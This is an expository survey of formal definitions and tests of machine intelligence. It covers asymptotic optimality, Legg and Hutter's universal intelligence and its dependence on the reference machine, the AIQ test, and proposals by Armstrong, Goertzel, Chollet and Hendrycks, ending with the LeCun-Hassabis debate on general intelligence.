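One response to permanent mistakes is to judge an agent only by what it can still achieve. *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) defines two standards of this kind. Both compare the agent's expected future reward, with later rewards counting for less, to what a fully informed agent could expect if it took over at the same point. An agent is *strongly* asymptotically optimal if this gap shrinks to zero in every environment in the class. It is *weakly* asymptotically optimal if the average gap over time shrinks to zero. The weak standard allows infinitely many serious mistakes, as long as they take up a share of the agent's time that shrinks to zero.

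Lattimore and Hutter proved that no deterministic agent can meet the strong standard in all computable environments. In one environment, "up" pays 1/2 and "down" pays nothing. To be strongly optimal there, an agent must eventually stop making long runs of "down" moves, say at round 5,000. A second environment is identical until round 5,000, but afterwards pays 1 per round for "down" once the agent has chosen it enough times in a row. The agent never makes such a run, so it keeps earning 1/2 when a run would have been worth at least 3/4.

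The result doesn't extend to agents that randomise. An agent that explores with probability 1/t in round t never permanently stops exploring, although on average it explores only about 14 times in the first million rounds. In *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019) use random exploration in an agent called Inq, which is more likely to explore when it expects to learn more. They prove that Inq, which is incomputable like AIXI, is strongly asymptotically optimal in all computable environments, including random ones, provided it doesn't become more and more farsighted.

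AIXI fails even the weak standard because it can stop exploring. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* gives a simplified example. One action always gives a reward of 1/2. The other gives 0 until some unknown round and 1 from then on, but the agent initially assigns a 50% probability to that round never coming. Trying the second action once at the start is worthwhile. If the agent tries it in round 100 and gets nothing, it assigns a 99% probability to the action never giving a reward, and the expected gain from trying again is less than the 1/2 it would give up. If the action starts giving rewards in round 5,000, the agent will never find out. This behavior is hard to call stupid, since the agent did what its evidence supported.

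BayesExp adds the missing exploration. It normally maximises expected reward under its current beliefs, as AIXI does, but whenever it could expect to learn more than a threshold amount, it spends a period acting purely to gain information. It gradually lowers this threshold. Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, cites Lattimore's result that BayesExp is weakly asymptotically optimal, provided the distance it looks ahead grows more slowly than its age. BayesExp is also incomputable, and no computable deterministic agent meets even the weak standard, because an environment can give a reward of 1 for exactly the actions that the agent won't take. Lattimore and Hutter reply that such an environment is about as complex as the agent, and that the world doesn't generally seem to be adversarial. They concede that an environment containing another learner could lead to an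 arms race.

A more serious problem is that an agent can meet either standard by entering a trap, where no action is better than any other. Lattimore and Hutter acknowledged this from the start. Leike and Hutter add that BayesExp has to take exploratory actions that, by its own estimates, are very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous.

*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* explains why agents of this kind have to keep trying everything. If an agent gives up a course of action for good, there is a computable environment that matches everything it has seen so far and in which one more attempt would bring the maximum reward forever. An agent that must eventually do well in *every* computable environment can't ignore that possibility, however unlikely it is. One author recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough.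 He worried that he might be missing out but never tested it, whereas asymptotic optimality would have required him to jump.

Guarantees become more useful if an agent can recover from its mistakes. Leike calls an environment recoverable if an agent that has acted badly can switch to the best policy and lose less and less by having started late. In such environments, with suitable discounting, an agent whose expected gap shrinks to zero also has its average regret, measured from the beginning, shrink to zero. Thompson sampling, for example, achieves this. It repeatedly picks an environment at random according to its current beliefs and acts for a while as if that were the true one.

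Where mistakes may be permanent, an agent can instead let someone else explore. The same paper that recalls the childhood question proposes an agent called Mentee, which explores by handing control to a mentor, and does so more often when it expects to learn more. In the long run, Mentee does at least as well as its mentor and asks for help less and less often. The mentor doesn't have to be an expert, but Mentee's exploration is only as safe as the mentor's choices.

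## Measuring intelligence over all computable environments

Mentee's guarantee holds in every environment of a large class. Legg and Hutter's measure, which they call universal intelligence, instead allows failures in some environments and takes a weighted sum over all computable ones:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent's policy and μ is an environment. V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in that environment, and 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight under the simplicity prior. We multiply the two for each environment and add up the results.

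The sum includes random environments as long as a program can calculate their probabilities. Legg and Hutter leave out incomputable environments because nobody could use them in a test and most of them have no structure to learn.

They also require that no environment give more than 1 in total reward, however long it lasts. The usual alternative is to discount later rewards at a fixed rate, but that limits how far ahead an agent has reason to plan. If each reward counts for 95% as much as one a round earlier, the limit is about 20 rounds, and some tasks need more. Capping the total lets each environment have its own reward schedule. One might give 1/2 in the first round, 1/4 in the second and so on, whenever the agent presses a different button from the last one it pressed. A drawback is that lucky early moves in simple environments can count for more than good play in difficult ones (Hibbard,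 2008, *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence*).

The weights depend on an environment's complexity, not its difficulty. An environment with a very long description is easy if it always gives the maximum reward. Legg and Hutter use complexity because the agent has to guess which environment it is in, and they want to reward agents for applying Occam's razor, which means preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the observations.

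### AIXI and simpler agents

An agent that acts at random gets a low score, since it misses even the simplest patterns. Deep Blue also scores very low, because chess is only one environment and a fairly complex one. Legg and Hutter place both below an agent that keeps a table of which action has brought the best rewards after each observation and tries a random action 10% of the time.

This agent still can't learn to alternate between two buttons because it doesn't remember its last action, but a version with a longer memory can. Looking more than one round ahead also improves the agent. In one of their examples, an agent at the bottom of a playground slide can rest for a small reward or climb for none, and sliding down afterwards gives a much larger reward. Over two rounds, climbing and sliding gives about five times as much reward as resting, but an agent that considers only the next reward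 never climbs on purpose.

AIXI gets the highest possible score. Before each action, it weights every computable environment by its simplicity and by how well it fits the history so far. It then works out how the future could unfold in each one and takes the action with the highest expected total reward. No computer can do this, partly because no program can calculate K.

Computable agents can nevertheless come as close to AIXI's score as we like. Leike and Hutter prove this for a version of the measure that discounts later rewards. An agent could store AIXI's actions for the first *k* rounds in a table and do anything afterwards. If *k* is large enough, the later rewards hardly affect its score. Such a table would be too large to build in practice, but Legg and Hutter say they would count even an agent with an absurdly large table as intelligent, since they care only about what it achieves.

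### What a defeat costs

As in Legg's construction, an environment that defeats a deterministic computable agent takes at most a fixed number of bits more to describe than the agent does. Ignoring those bits, the environment's weight is about 2⁻¹⁰ for a 10-bit agent and 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ for a 1,000-bit agent. An agent can lose at most the environment's weight, because the total reward in any environment is at most 1. The 10-bit agent therefore loses up to about a thousandth of a point, and the 1,000-bit agent loses less than 10⁻³⁰⁰.

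A long program doesn't by itself protect an agent's score. Suppose a 1,000-bit program consists mostly of useless code and always presses the left button. An environment that always puts the prize behind the right button defeats it and takes very few bits to describe, so the agent loses a substantial part of its score. The loss is small only if the environment has no short description, so it depends on how simple a pattern the agent missed.

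AIXI can lose too. Nobody can run a copy of it inside a game, but Hibbard notes that an environment could contain a table of AIXI's behaviour over the first *n* rounds. The environment could then give AIXI no reward in those rounds and give some other agent the full reward. With two buttons, the table needs about one bit per round, so an environment that defeats AIXI for 100 rounds has a weight of roughly 2⁻¹⁰⁰. AIXI still has the highest total score, because any agent that did better in that environment would lose at least as much in others.

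The measure also gives agents no reason to randomise, although randomness protected Hedge from an adversary. An agent that tosses a coin to choose between two policies gets the average of their scores, so it can't beat the better one. This is because the weights are fixed before anyone looks at the agent, whereas the programmer with the two-button game looks at the agent first.

Legg and Hutter use the game with twenty $10 notes to defend this way of scoring. Suppose the player tried "no" twice in the first twelve rounds and otherwise said yes, and compare the two possible answers in round 13:

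| Answer in round 13 | Notes won in the ordinary game | Notes won if "yes" is fatal in round 13 |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 18 | 10 |
| No | 17 | 17 |

Saying yes gains one note in the ordinary game and loses seven in the fatal one, so it is the better answer on average if the fatal game has less than a seventh of the ordinary game's weight. This condition holds if the extra clause takes at least three bits. Legg and Hutter conclude that a test should reward the sensible choice on average, even if it sometimes leads to failure.

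In the table, death means only losing the remaining notes. With a 20-bit clause, a player who values their life at more than about a million notes should apparently say no. The mirror-image game, which kills people for saying *no*, roughly cancels this danger, but only if the two games have nearly equal weights, which not every way of measuring complexity gives them.

Legg and Hutter also use the weights to answer the No Free Lunch objection, since the theorem applies only if the weights are uniform. They allowed that a more general theorem might limit the scores of computable agents. If people scored above such a limit, it would prove that human thought has an incomputable element. Because computable agents can come arbitrarily close to AIXI, no such limit can apply to all of them, at least with discounting, though agents of a realistic size could still face one.

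### The choice of reference machine

The main criticism of the measure is that K depends on the reference machine, which we can think of as a programming language. An environment that takes ten bits to describe in one language may take a thousand in another.

Any universal machine can run another's programs with the help of a translator, so switching machines changes K by at most the length of the translator, whatever we are describing. Researchers in algorithmic information theory, the field that studies K, therefore usually treat the choice of machine as unimportant. *Realism about the external world* (2026) explains that they prove only theorems that hold for every universal machine. For example, when a predictor based on Solomonoff induction forecasts a deterministic computable sequence, changing machines adds at most a fixed number of mistakes.

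A fixed number of bits can be a serious problem for a measure of intelligence. A 100-bit translator can change an environment's weight by a factor of 2¹⁰⁰, enough to reverse the ranking of two agents. Legg and Hutter acknowledged that rankings could change, but expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents as long as the reference machine was simple.

Hibbard showed how bad the effect can be by constructing a machine that can be set up to favour any environment. If we choose chess, the one-bit program "1" runs the chess environment. A program that starts with between one and 20 zeros followed by a 1 never halts. After 21 zeros, the machine treats the rest of the program as an ordinary machine would. Chess then has a weight of 1/2, and all other environments together have a weight of less than a millionth. An agent's universal intelligence is almost exactly half its expected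 reward at chess, so Deep Blue would be one of the most intelligent agents possible by this measure.

Leike and Hutter use a similar method against AIXI. They take the first action that AIXI would choose and construct an environment that forever gives zero reward after this action and maximum reward after any other. They then choose a reference machine that gives this environment, say, 99.9% of the weight. AIXI scores at most 0.001, while an agent that starts with a different action scores at least 0.999, even if it ignores everything that happens afterwards.

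This doesn't contradict AIXI having the highest possible score, because here AIXI plans with one machine and the test uses another. The environment isn't complicated. It is like the trap that punishes a first press of the left button, except that its mirror image now has almost no weight.

A badly chosen machine can also spoil AIXI's planning. Leike and Hutter's example is the dogmatic prior, which can be built around any computable policy, such as "always press left". It favors a world that looks completely normal while the agent follows that policy. The first time the agent does anything else, it goes to "hell", where the reward is 0 forever. The dogmatic prior gives this world, say, ten times the weight of the usual mixture of environments.

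With this prior, AIXI believes that pressing right has a 10/11 chance of sending it to hell and a 1/11 chance of leaving it somewhere normal. Even if pressing right would earn the maximum reward in the normal case, the expected reward is only about 0.09. AIXI will therefore keep pressing left as long as it expects that to earn more than 0.1. It also never finds out whether hell exists, because the two possibilities look identical until it presses right, so the odds stay at ten to one.

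This is worse than the player who gave crooked coins no weight, because the dogmatic prior gives *every* computable environment some weight and the agent still doesn't learn. In a prediction task, a dogmatic prior can make AIXI follow a policy that gets only a third of the bits right, while tossing a coin would get half. The threat of a lifetime in hell doesn't work if AIXI cares only about the next reward.

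A sequence predictor is less vulnerable to a bad prior than an agent is. The predictor sees the next bit whatever it guessed, but a bad prior can discourage an agent from taking the action that would correct its beliefs.

Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI's intelligence depends on the choice of machine. An AIXI with a dogmatic prior can get close to the lowest possible score on an ordinary version of the test. Any computable policy, including "do nothing", can get close to the highest possible score on some version.

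For agents with a limited lifetime, some machines even make all policies equally intelligent. Suppose an agent lives for 50 rounds and has two buttons, and every program must begin with 50 bits that specify the rounds in which to swap the buttons. Every pattern of swaps takes 50 bits, so all patterns have equal weight, and every sequence of presses has the same expected reward. Weighting by program length therefore avoids the No Free Lunch problem only if the machine also makes some useful patterns shorter than others.

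### The search for a natural machine

These machines look contrived, and a natural response is to exclude them. The difficulty is in saying what makes a machine natural.

One option is to require short translators between the chosen machine and a standard one. Leike and Hutter object that this only moves the problem to the choice of the standard machine. Their estimates also suggest that a dogmatic machine for a simple policy could meet a fairly strict limit on translator length. The dogmatic machine in the example above needs only about four extra bits to run the standard machine's programs. The translator in the other direction has to describe the policy that AIXI must obey, but "always press left" has a very short description.

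The physicist Markus Müller tried to avoid choosing a standard machine. As Leike and Hutter describe it, he imagined machines simulating one another, with a simulation being more likely if it needed a shorter translator. He looked for a stable distribution that would measure how natural each machine is, but proved that none exists.

*Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (Young, 2026) studies averaging over all universal machines instead of picking one. For sequence prediction, every such average is the prior of some single universal machine, so averaging doesn't produce anything more neutral. Someone also has to choose each machine's weight. Young does prove that the averaged prior learns from experience. As it receives more sequences from the same computable source, its average extra error compared with a forecaster who knows the source shrinks to zero. An agent with a dogmatic prior can't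 count on this benefit, because it avoids the actions that would provide the data.

Another proposal, from *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (2025), is to use the agent's environment as the reference machine. The paper describes an agent that is itself a computation inside its environment, and such an environment can serve as the reference machine because it can run any program. This settles the choice of machine for any given world, but the complexity of two agents in different worlds would be measured in different languages.

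Hibbard also starts from the physical universe, which may contain no more than about 10⁹⁰ bits of information. That would make it a finite-state machine, a system with a limited number of possible states. Hibbard therefore replaces the infinite set of environments with finite-state machines and gives equal weight to all machines with the same number of states. He also requires that an environment never return to an earlier state, which he argues is true of our universe because of the second law of thermodynamics.

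Under these assumptions, all agents have exactly the same intelligence. Whenever an agent acts, the environment is in a state it hasn't been in before. For every machine that gives a reward of 1 for that action in that state, there is another that is identical except that it gives 0. Both have behaved the same way up to this point, so the agent can't tell which one it is in.

Learning is still possible in our universe despite this result. People learn by noticing that a new situation resembles an old one, but such resemblances don't help when environments are weighted equally. Hibbard concludes that a useful measure must weight environments so that the past helps predict the future. He suggests writing environments in an ordinary programming language with numerical operations, which would make them more like the physical world. He also sets a minimum and maximum program length, so that a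 few very short programs can't dominate the score.

Hibbard also objects that Occam's razor favours short programs as answers, whereas the programs in an intelligence test are questions, and longer questions tend to be harder. A minimum length would help with this objection too. The weights must eventually shrink towards zero if there are infinitely many environments, but a test with a finite number can give harder questions more weight.

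*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) goes further and rejects Occam's razor as a basis for the measure, though it supports judging decisions across a wide range of environments. If that criticism is right, finding a natural machine wouldn't be enough. Bad priors are also still an open problem for AIXI, and *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) repeats the warning that they can prevent it from ever learning to act optimally. Yet Genewein and colleagues, including Legg and Hutter, still treat universal AI as the endpoint of a continuum of machine intelligence and use it as a formal basis for discussing superintelligence.

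### Turning the measure into a test

Nobody can calculate universal intelligence exactly, but we can estimate it by testing agents on a random sample of environments. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) introduces such a test, the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient (AIQ).

Legg and Veness base their reference machine on BF, a programming language with only eight symbols. To create an environment, they generate random symbols until they reach one that marks the end of the program. Short programs turn up more often than long ones, so the sample already has roughly the right weights and they don't need to calculate K. In each round, the program reads the agent's recent actions and outputs a reward between −100 and 100, followed by an observation. Legg and Veness discard programs that run for more than 1,000 steps in a round. They also add an instruction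 that produces random symbols, so that some environments are unpredictable.

They also run each program twice, the second time with all rewards reversed, so an agent that acts at random scores zero on average. The reversal also protects against traps like the one Leike and Hutter used against AIXI, because for every game that punishes a certain first action, the test contains another that rewards it. The reversal wouldn't prevent someone from choosing a machine that favours chess.

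Legg and Veness tested most of their agents on 10,000 sampled programs. With 100,000 rounds per program, the ranking from lowest to highest was:

1. Random, which scored zero, as intended.
2. Freq, which usually takes the action with the best average reward and ignores its observations.
3. Three versions of Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the long-term value of each action in each situation. The simplest version scored lowest, and one that adjusts its own learning rate scored highest.
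4. MC-AIXI, an approximation of AIXI that plans by simulating possible futures.

The researchers expected this order. MC-AIXI lost its lead in shorter runs because it learns slowly, while the others kept their order. Giving MC-AIXI more simulations for planning raised its score. The ranking stayed the same after small changes to the machine, such as adding symbols or giving the observation before the reward.

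These results are some evidence that a simple machine chosen without much thought can give sensible rankings. They don't show that most simple machines would give similar rankings, since the small changes all produced close variants of the same language. Legg and Veness called dependence on the machine perhaps the most worrying problem and described their experiment as a single data point. They expect AIXI to score well on any machine if agents can first train on samples from the test. In Leike and Hutter's rigged version, AIXI would presumably fall into the trap in its first practice game and try a different action in the next.

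The test provides almost no evidence about how an agent would perform against an adversary that has read its code. If an environment that defeats a particular agent takes 1,000 bits to specify, the chance of finding it among 10,000 random programs is less than 10⁻²⁹⁶. Almost 40% of the valid programs in the sample had ten symbols or fewer. The researchers found those with fewer than five symbols not very interesting, and by 30 symbols many environments seemed incomprehensible to them.

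Hernández-Orallo (2016), in *AI Evaluation*, similarly argues that most environments fail to separate good agents from bad ones, because every agent gets the same score or becomes stuck after a few steps. Test designers can exclude environments where mistakes can be fatal, but then the test no longer measures how agents deal with traps. Giving most of the weight to tiny environments makes the results depend more on the reference machine.

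Hernández-Orallo and colleagues tested people and a Q-learning program in a different set of environments, which had only three, six or nine states. The people did no better than the program. Legg and Veness suspect this was because the environments had simple random patterns, which suit algorithms better than people. Hernández-Orallo agrees that the test failed to show the real difference between the people and the program, and lists the absence of noise and social behaviour among its many limitations. Such a test can rank similar programs sensibly and still give misleading results when it compares very different agents.

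Even if most environments are uninformative, an intelligence test can't rely on a single deterministic environment, however well chosen, as Alexander (2019) proves in *Intelligence via ultrafilters*. For any deterministic agent in that environment, a second agent can follow a fixed list of the first agent's actions while ignoring every observation and reward. It earns exactly the same total reward, so the test would have to rate the two agents as equally intelligent.

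Something similar has happened with intelligence tests for people. Hernández-Orallo describes a program from 2003, fewer than 1,000 lines long, that averaged about 96 on twelve IQ tests, close to the human average. Its authors wrote it for kinds of questions they had already seen, and they said it was not intelligent.

Alexander instead lets infinitely many environments vote on which of two agents is more intelligent. Each environment votes for the agent that earned more reward there, by any margin. A rule then decides which sets of environments are large enough to win. If there were finitely many voters, Arrow's impossibility theorem implies that any rule meeting a few reasonable conditions would let a single environment, the "dictator", decide every comparison. Having infinitely many voters allows rules without a dictator, and under these rules no finite group of environments can affect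 the result.

Universal intelligence works the opposite way. As Hibbard observes, a finite number of environments determines nearly all of an agent's score, whichever reference machine we use. Under Alexander's rules, an agent could lose in a million environments built to defeat it without falling in the ranking, but it could also fail a million simple tests that any child would pass and keep its place. Alexander's method is even further from a practical test because there are many such rules to choose from, and mathematicians can prove that they exist but can't write one down.

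Hernández-Orallo notes that a randomly generated environment is extremely unlikely to contain social behaviour. A random sample of environments will therefore include almost no rivals, teachers or cheats, even though people use their intelligence in large part to deal with others. He and his colleagues have proposed generating environments that already contain other agents. This would make opponents much more common, but the score would then depend on which agents the designers put in.

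## Definitions that limit which environments count

Universal intelligence covers every computable environment, but the choice of reference machine favours some environments over others. Several researchers instead limit or weight the environments explicitly in their definitions. They disagree about who should choose and on what grounds, and therefore about how much a failure in a strange or hostile environment matters.

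### No domains of stupidity

Stuart Armstrong restricts the environments least. In *General intelligence test*, he requires that an agent not perform stupidly in a novel environment, and he lets the tester pick any environment.

Armstrong's proposal grew out of his criticism of the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a human in a text conversation. The conversation tests generality only because the judge can steer it anywhere. Anyone who knows the questions in advance can write a program that answers them, and with so many human conversations online, a fairly simple program might succeed even without that knowledge. Armstrong would test the machine outside the area it was built for, without announcing the test, and he might change the rules or cheat. The particular task hardly matters, because the result is informative only if the tester could have chosen a different one.

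The test therefore consists entirely of coping with unusual environments. One reader imagined a world where whatever has happened before is less likely to happen again, and asked whether people would fail there and what use a definition is if nothing satisfies it. Another replied that we could learn this pattern, and added that the pattern can't apply to itself, or it would have stopped holding by now. A pack of cards works a little like this. Once the dealer has turned over the ace of spades, it can't turn up again until the next shuffle, and good players use this.

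In a harsher world, no event would carry any information about any other. A reader pointed out that we could notice this too, and would then know that prediction was hopeless. An agent in that world couldn't do better than chance, but its failure wouldn't show a lack of intelligence.

Readers also objected that people fail in more ordinary situations, such as looking for a typo in a web page's code. Armstrong agrees that humans are stupid in many domains, but he answers that generality comes in degrees, and that groups of people with computers and enough time have more of it than individuals do. This keeps the definition from excluding everyone, but it means a single stupid failure no longer settles whether an agent is generally intelligent. We would need to know how many domains the agent fails in and how much each one matters, which brings back the problem of weighting domains.

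A tester who looks for tasks outside a machine's competence, and who is willing to cheat, is already something of an adversary. But losing to an adversary isn't always a sign of stupidity. In the two-button game, a program could reasonably lose the first few rounds. If it has lost a thousand in a row and still hasn't looked for a way to choose at random, such as tossing a coin, it seems fair to call it stupid.

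### Intelligence relative to a distribution

The AI researcher Ben Goertzel wants the weights stated in advance. Goertzel (2010), in *Toward a Formal Characterization of Real-World General Intelligence*, replaces Legg and Hutter's simplicity weights with any distribution that suits the purpose, and gives goals their own weights. Leaving out a term for how long each goal reasonably takes, his "pragmatic general intelligence" is:

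Π(π) = Σ ν(μ) × γ(g, μ) × V(π, μ, g)

Here ν(μ) is the weight of environment μ, γ(g, μ) is the weight of goal g in that environment, and V is the agent's expected success in achieving the goal.

Suppose we want a household robot, so we give kitchens 99% of the weight and chess 1%. A robot that achieves 80% of its goals in kitchens and none at chess scores 0.792, while a program that always wins at chess and does nothing in kitchens scores 0.01. If we swap the weights, the robot scores 0.008 and the chess program scores 0.99.

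Goertzel allows this because real minds have limited resources. In *Generative AI vs. AGI* (2023), he argues that these limits probably rule out arbitrarily general intelligence, so every real intelligence is biased towards certain goals and environments. Goertzel and Monroe, in *Toward a General Model of Human-Like General Intelligence*, expect such a system to combine general principles with structures that reflect the tasks and surroundings in which it arose.

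A second version of the measure divides achievement by the computing resources used. A program that succeeds 90% of the time with nine units of computing scores 0.1, and one that succeeds half the time with one unit scores 0.5. Legg and Hutter object that we don't normally judge intelligence relative to the resources something uses. *The General Theory of General Intelligence* (2021), Goertzel's survey of his work, suggests keeping achievement and resource use as separate objectives instead of combining them in one number.

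Anyone can give a specialist a high score by choosing a distribution that favours it, much as Hibbard did by choosing a reference machine that favoured chess. Goertzel partly answers this problem with a separate measure of breadth, which is the entropy of how an agent's competence is spread over different contexts. An agent that is equally good in eight equally weighted contexts has a breadth of 3 bits, and one that is good in only one of them has a breadth of zero. An agent that is equally bad in all eight also has a breadth of 3 bits, so breadth is informative only alongside the main score.

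Breadth also depends on the distribution. If chess has 99% of the weight and kitchens 1%, even an agent that is equally good at both has a breadth of only about 0.08 bits. We therefore can't use the measure to choose the distribution, but its advantage is that critics can see and dispute the weights.

An unusual environment matters under this definition if the chosen distribution gives it weight, and an adversarial one matters if the distribution includes opponents. Goertzel himself doubts that the approach works for every kind of mind. In *Are Prediction and Reward Relevant to Superintelligences?* (2012), he wonders whether anyone could usefully describe minds far beyond ours in terms of reward.

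### Learning efficiently within a scope

Performance alone is a weak measure of intelligence, even on a well-chosen distribution of environments. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) argues that developers can achieve skill at any known task by building in the answers or supplying unlimited training data. A program that looks up the closest match in a large enough table of situations and responses could play any given video game well and still be useless outside that game.

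Chollet therefore measures how efficiently a system acquires skills. If two systems start with similar knowledge and get the same amount of practice at tasks neither has seen before, the more intelligent one is the one that ends up more skilled. He applies this within a "scope", the range of tasks we care about and the system can learn, and makes three adjustments:

- **Priors.** Chollet estimates how much of the solution was already in the system before training. If a solution takes 1,000 bits to describe from scratch but only 100 bits given the untrained system, the system started with 90% of it.
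- **Experience.** He counts only information that is relevant and new to the learner. If one learner needs ten lessons and another needs a hundred, the first is charged for ten, even if both sit through the whole course.
- **Generalisation difficulty.** He asks how far the test goes beyond the training, using Kolmogorov complexity.

Let T be the shortest program that performs perfectly in training, and S the shortest one that performs well enough in the test. The generalisation difficulty is K(S given T) / K(S), where K(S given T) is the length of the shortest program that turns T into S. If S takes 1,000 bits but only 200 given T, the difficulty is 0.2. If T passes the test unchanged, the difficulty is zero and the task doesn't measure adaptation to novelty.

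This leads Chollet to qualify Occam's razor. In one of his examples, a program learns that −0.75 has the label "false" and 0.15 has the label "true". The simplest rule is to call positive numbers true, but that rule mislabels a test case of −0.1 whose label is "true". A longer program that stores both examples and copies the label of the nearer one gets it right, because −0.1 is closer to 0.15. So a program that can handle surprises has to keep extra information that seemed useless during training.

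Chollet thinks a good test must use tasks that are new to both the system and its developers. But he wants the tasks to stay within the human experience, and he calls the ability to handle new tasks across that whole range "generality". He rejects the broader goal of "universality", which would cover any task that anyone could practically tackle in our universe.

People aren't universal in this sense. When asked for the shortest route through a few points on a map, they find one that is close to the shortest possible. When asked for the longest route, they do worse than the simple rule of always going to the farthest remaining point, even though the instructions are no more complicated. Chollet attributes the difference to our evolved talent for navigation, which helps only with finding short routes. People also struggle to multiply ten-digit numbers in their heads and can hardly solve packing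 puzzles in four dimensions.

Chollet considers a human-centred scope necessary, despite the objection that it is arbitrary. He agrees that the value of a scope is subjective, but argues that we can't yet assess tasks that have nothing to do with us, and that we probably wouldn't recognise a system that was good only at such tasks as intelligent. He notes that people rarely credit octopuses with intelligence for their camouflage, however complex and adaptable it is.

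Adversaries can still be part of the human scope. OpenAI Five, a program for the video game Dota 2, trained on 45,000 years' worth of play and beat top players. Within days of its public release, players who weren't champions found strategies that reliably beat it. They chose those strategies because Five handled them badly, but the game was still the one it had trained for. Chollet reasonably treats this as evidence that Five was brittle. Losing in a game that contained a copy of Five's own code would have been much weaker evidence of brittleness.

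### Matching an educated adult

Others define the scope by listing human abilities. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) say that an artificial general intelligence (AGI) must match or exceed "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". They take their list from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from people's results on many tests. The theory arranges abilities in a hierarchy, with general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning and memory below it, and dozens of narrow skills at the bottom. Hendrycks and colleagues test AI systems in ten broad areas with tasks like those psychologists give people, and combine the results into a score on which 100% means AGI.

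*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) praises the approach for its precise reference group and its use of a century of work on test design. An AI has to match people across the whole profile, so exceptional knowledge can't make up for a poor long-term memory. The models tested in 2025 failed for reasons like this. But the definition doesn't specify whether an AI has to act on its own or may wait for a prompt.

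The list also omits some human abilities. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) compares the ten areas with a list of 16 that also includes smell, touch and movement.

Developers can also prepare a machine for human tests, as Chollet warned and as the short program with an average IQ score showed. Even when the questions are new, the tests contain only tasks that people can do, so an AI could score 100% and still be helpless in any environment that would baffle an educated adult.

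Hendrycks and colleagues defend the human standard by arguing that people are the only existing example of general intelligence. Psychologists use the word "general" for a statistical reason. People who do well on one kind of test tend to do well on others, and psychologists call the common factor *g*. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) observes that AI researchers have mostly debated general intelligence without referring to this work.

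But *g* can't show that human intelligence extends to tasks outside the tests. Chollet draws an analogy with physical fitness. Someone who runs well probably also swims and does sit-ups better than average, so a series of sports tests would reveal a general factor of fitness. But that wouldn't mean a very fit person could survive on Venus.

### The dispute between LeCun and Hassabis

In December 2025, two leading AI researchers argued publicly about whether human intelligence is general at all. Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then leaving Meta, said on a podcast that "there is no such thing as general intelligence". The Decoder reported in *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* that he thinks people use the term to mean human-level intelligence, which he considers highly specialised. He says humans seem general to themselves, but that this is an illusion.

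His main example was chess. Humans play it badly compared with computers because they can't explore possible moves fast enough or remember enough of them. He also mentioned Moravec's paradox, that what people find easy is often hard for machines, and vice versa. For example, computers have been able to do calculus for decades, but robots still can't do what any cat can.

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He accepted the No Free Lunch theorem's point that any finite system has to specialise to some extent in the kinds of problems it learns from. He called a system general if its architecture is, in theory, "capable of learning anything computable given enough time and memory (and data)". He compared brains and today's large AI models to Turing machines, idealised computers with unlimited memory that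 can run any program.

Chess also led Hassabis to the opposite conclusion. He finds it amazing that brains evolved for hunting and gathering can play as well as Magnus Carlsen does, though Carlsen, with limited time and memory, may not play perfectly. He is also amazed that people invented chess at all, as well as science and the Boeing 747.

LeCun answered that the disagreement was largely about words and that he objected to using "general" to mean "human-level". According to Benzinga's *Elon Musk Backs Demis Hassabis In Dispute With Meta's Yann LeCun*, he conceded that the brain is Turing complete in theory, meaning it could run any program given unlimited time and memory. But he said that under real constraints it is very inefficient at most computational problems and can represent only a vanishingly small fraction of all possible functions. Musk sided with Hassabis, writing "Demis is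 right".

Counting supports the claim about functions. A rule that answers yes or no for every 60-bit string covers about 10¹⁸ cases, so an arbitrary one takes about 10¹⁸ bits to write down. A mind with 10¹⁵ bits of memory could hold almost none of these rules. But nearly all of them are patternless lists, like the random sequences that dominate the No Free Lunch average, and being unable to memorise such lists is weak evidence against generality. LeCun's point about efficiency is stronger, because people are also bad at some tasks with simple rules, such as finding long routes.

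Hassabis's argument has a gap too. Someone with enough paper and patience can carry out any program that somebody else has written down, but discovering the program from experience is a different ability. Legg proved that every learning program, even with unlimited time, memory and data, fails to learn some computable sequence. If the brain is a computable learner, it can learn "anything computable" only if learning includes being told the answer. That may be enough for Hassabis's point about civilisation, since people acquire most of their skills with the help of others. In *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI Safety*, an online discussion of LeCun's views, one commenter similarly described people as able to learn "anything not everything".

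### Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence

LeCun then co-wrote *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026), which proposes a replacement for AGI. The paper replies to Hassabis that people have neither universal intelligence nor general intelligence as he defines it. Even if brains are roughly Turing complete, finite time, memory and attention limit them to a tiny share of possible problems. The paper argues that we overlook this because we can't perceive our own blind spots. Carlsen is good at chess only by human standards, and no human can match a bat at echolocation.

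The paper requires a definition to be feasible, consistent and measurable, and rejects most existing ones. It calls the definitions of Chollet and of Hendrycks and colleagues inconsistent because they describe a human range of abilities as general. This objection is mostly to the word "general", which Chollet had already said he was using in a limited sense.

Goldfeder and colleagues reject Legg and Hutter's definition as infeasible, because no finite system can be strong in every computable environment. But Legg and Hutter's measure doesn't require that, since an agent can fail in many environments and still score well. Goldfeder and colleagues also argue that if we divide a finite amount of energy among infinitely many tasks, the share for each approaches zero. This is true of equal shares, but if the first task gets half the energy, the second a quarter, and so on, every task gets some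 energy, and the important tasks can come first and get large shares.

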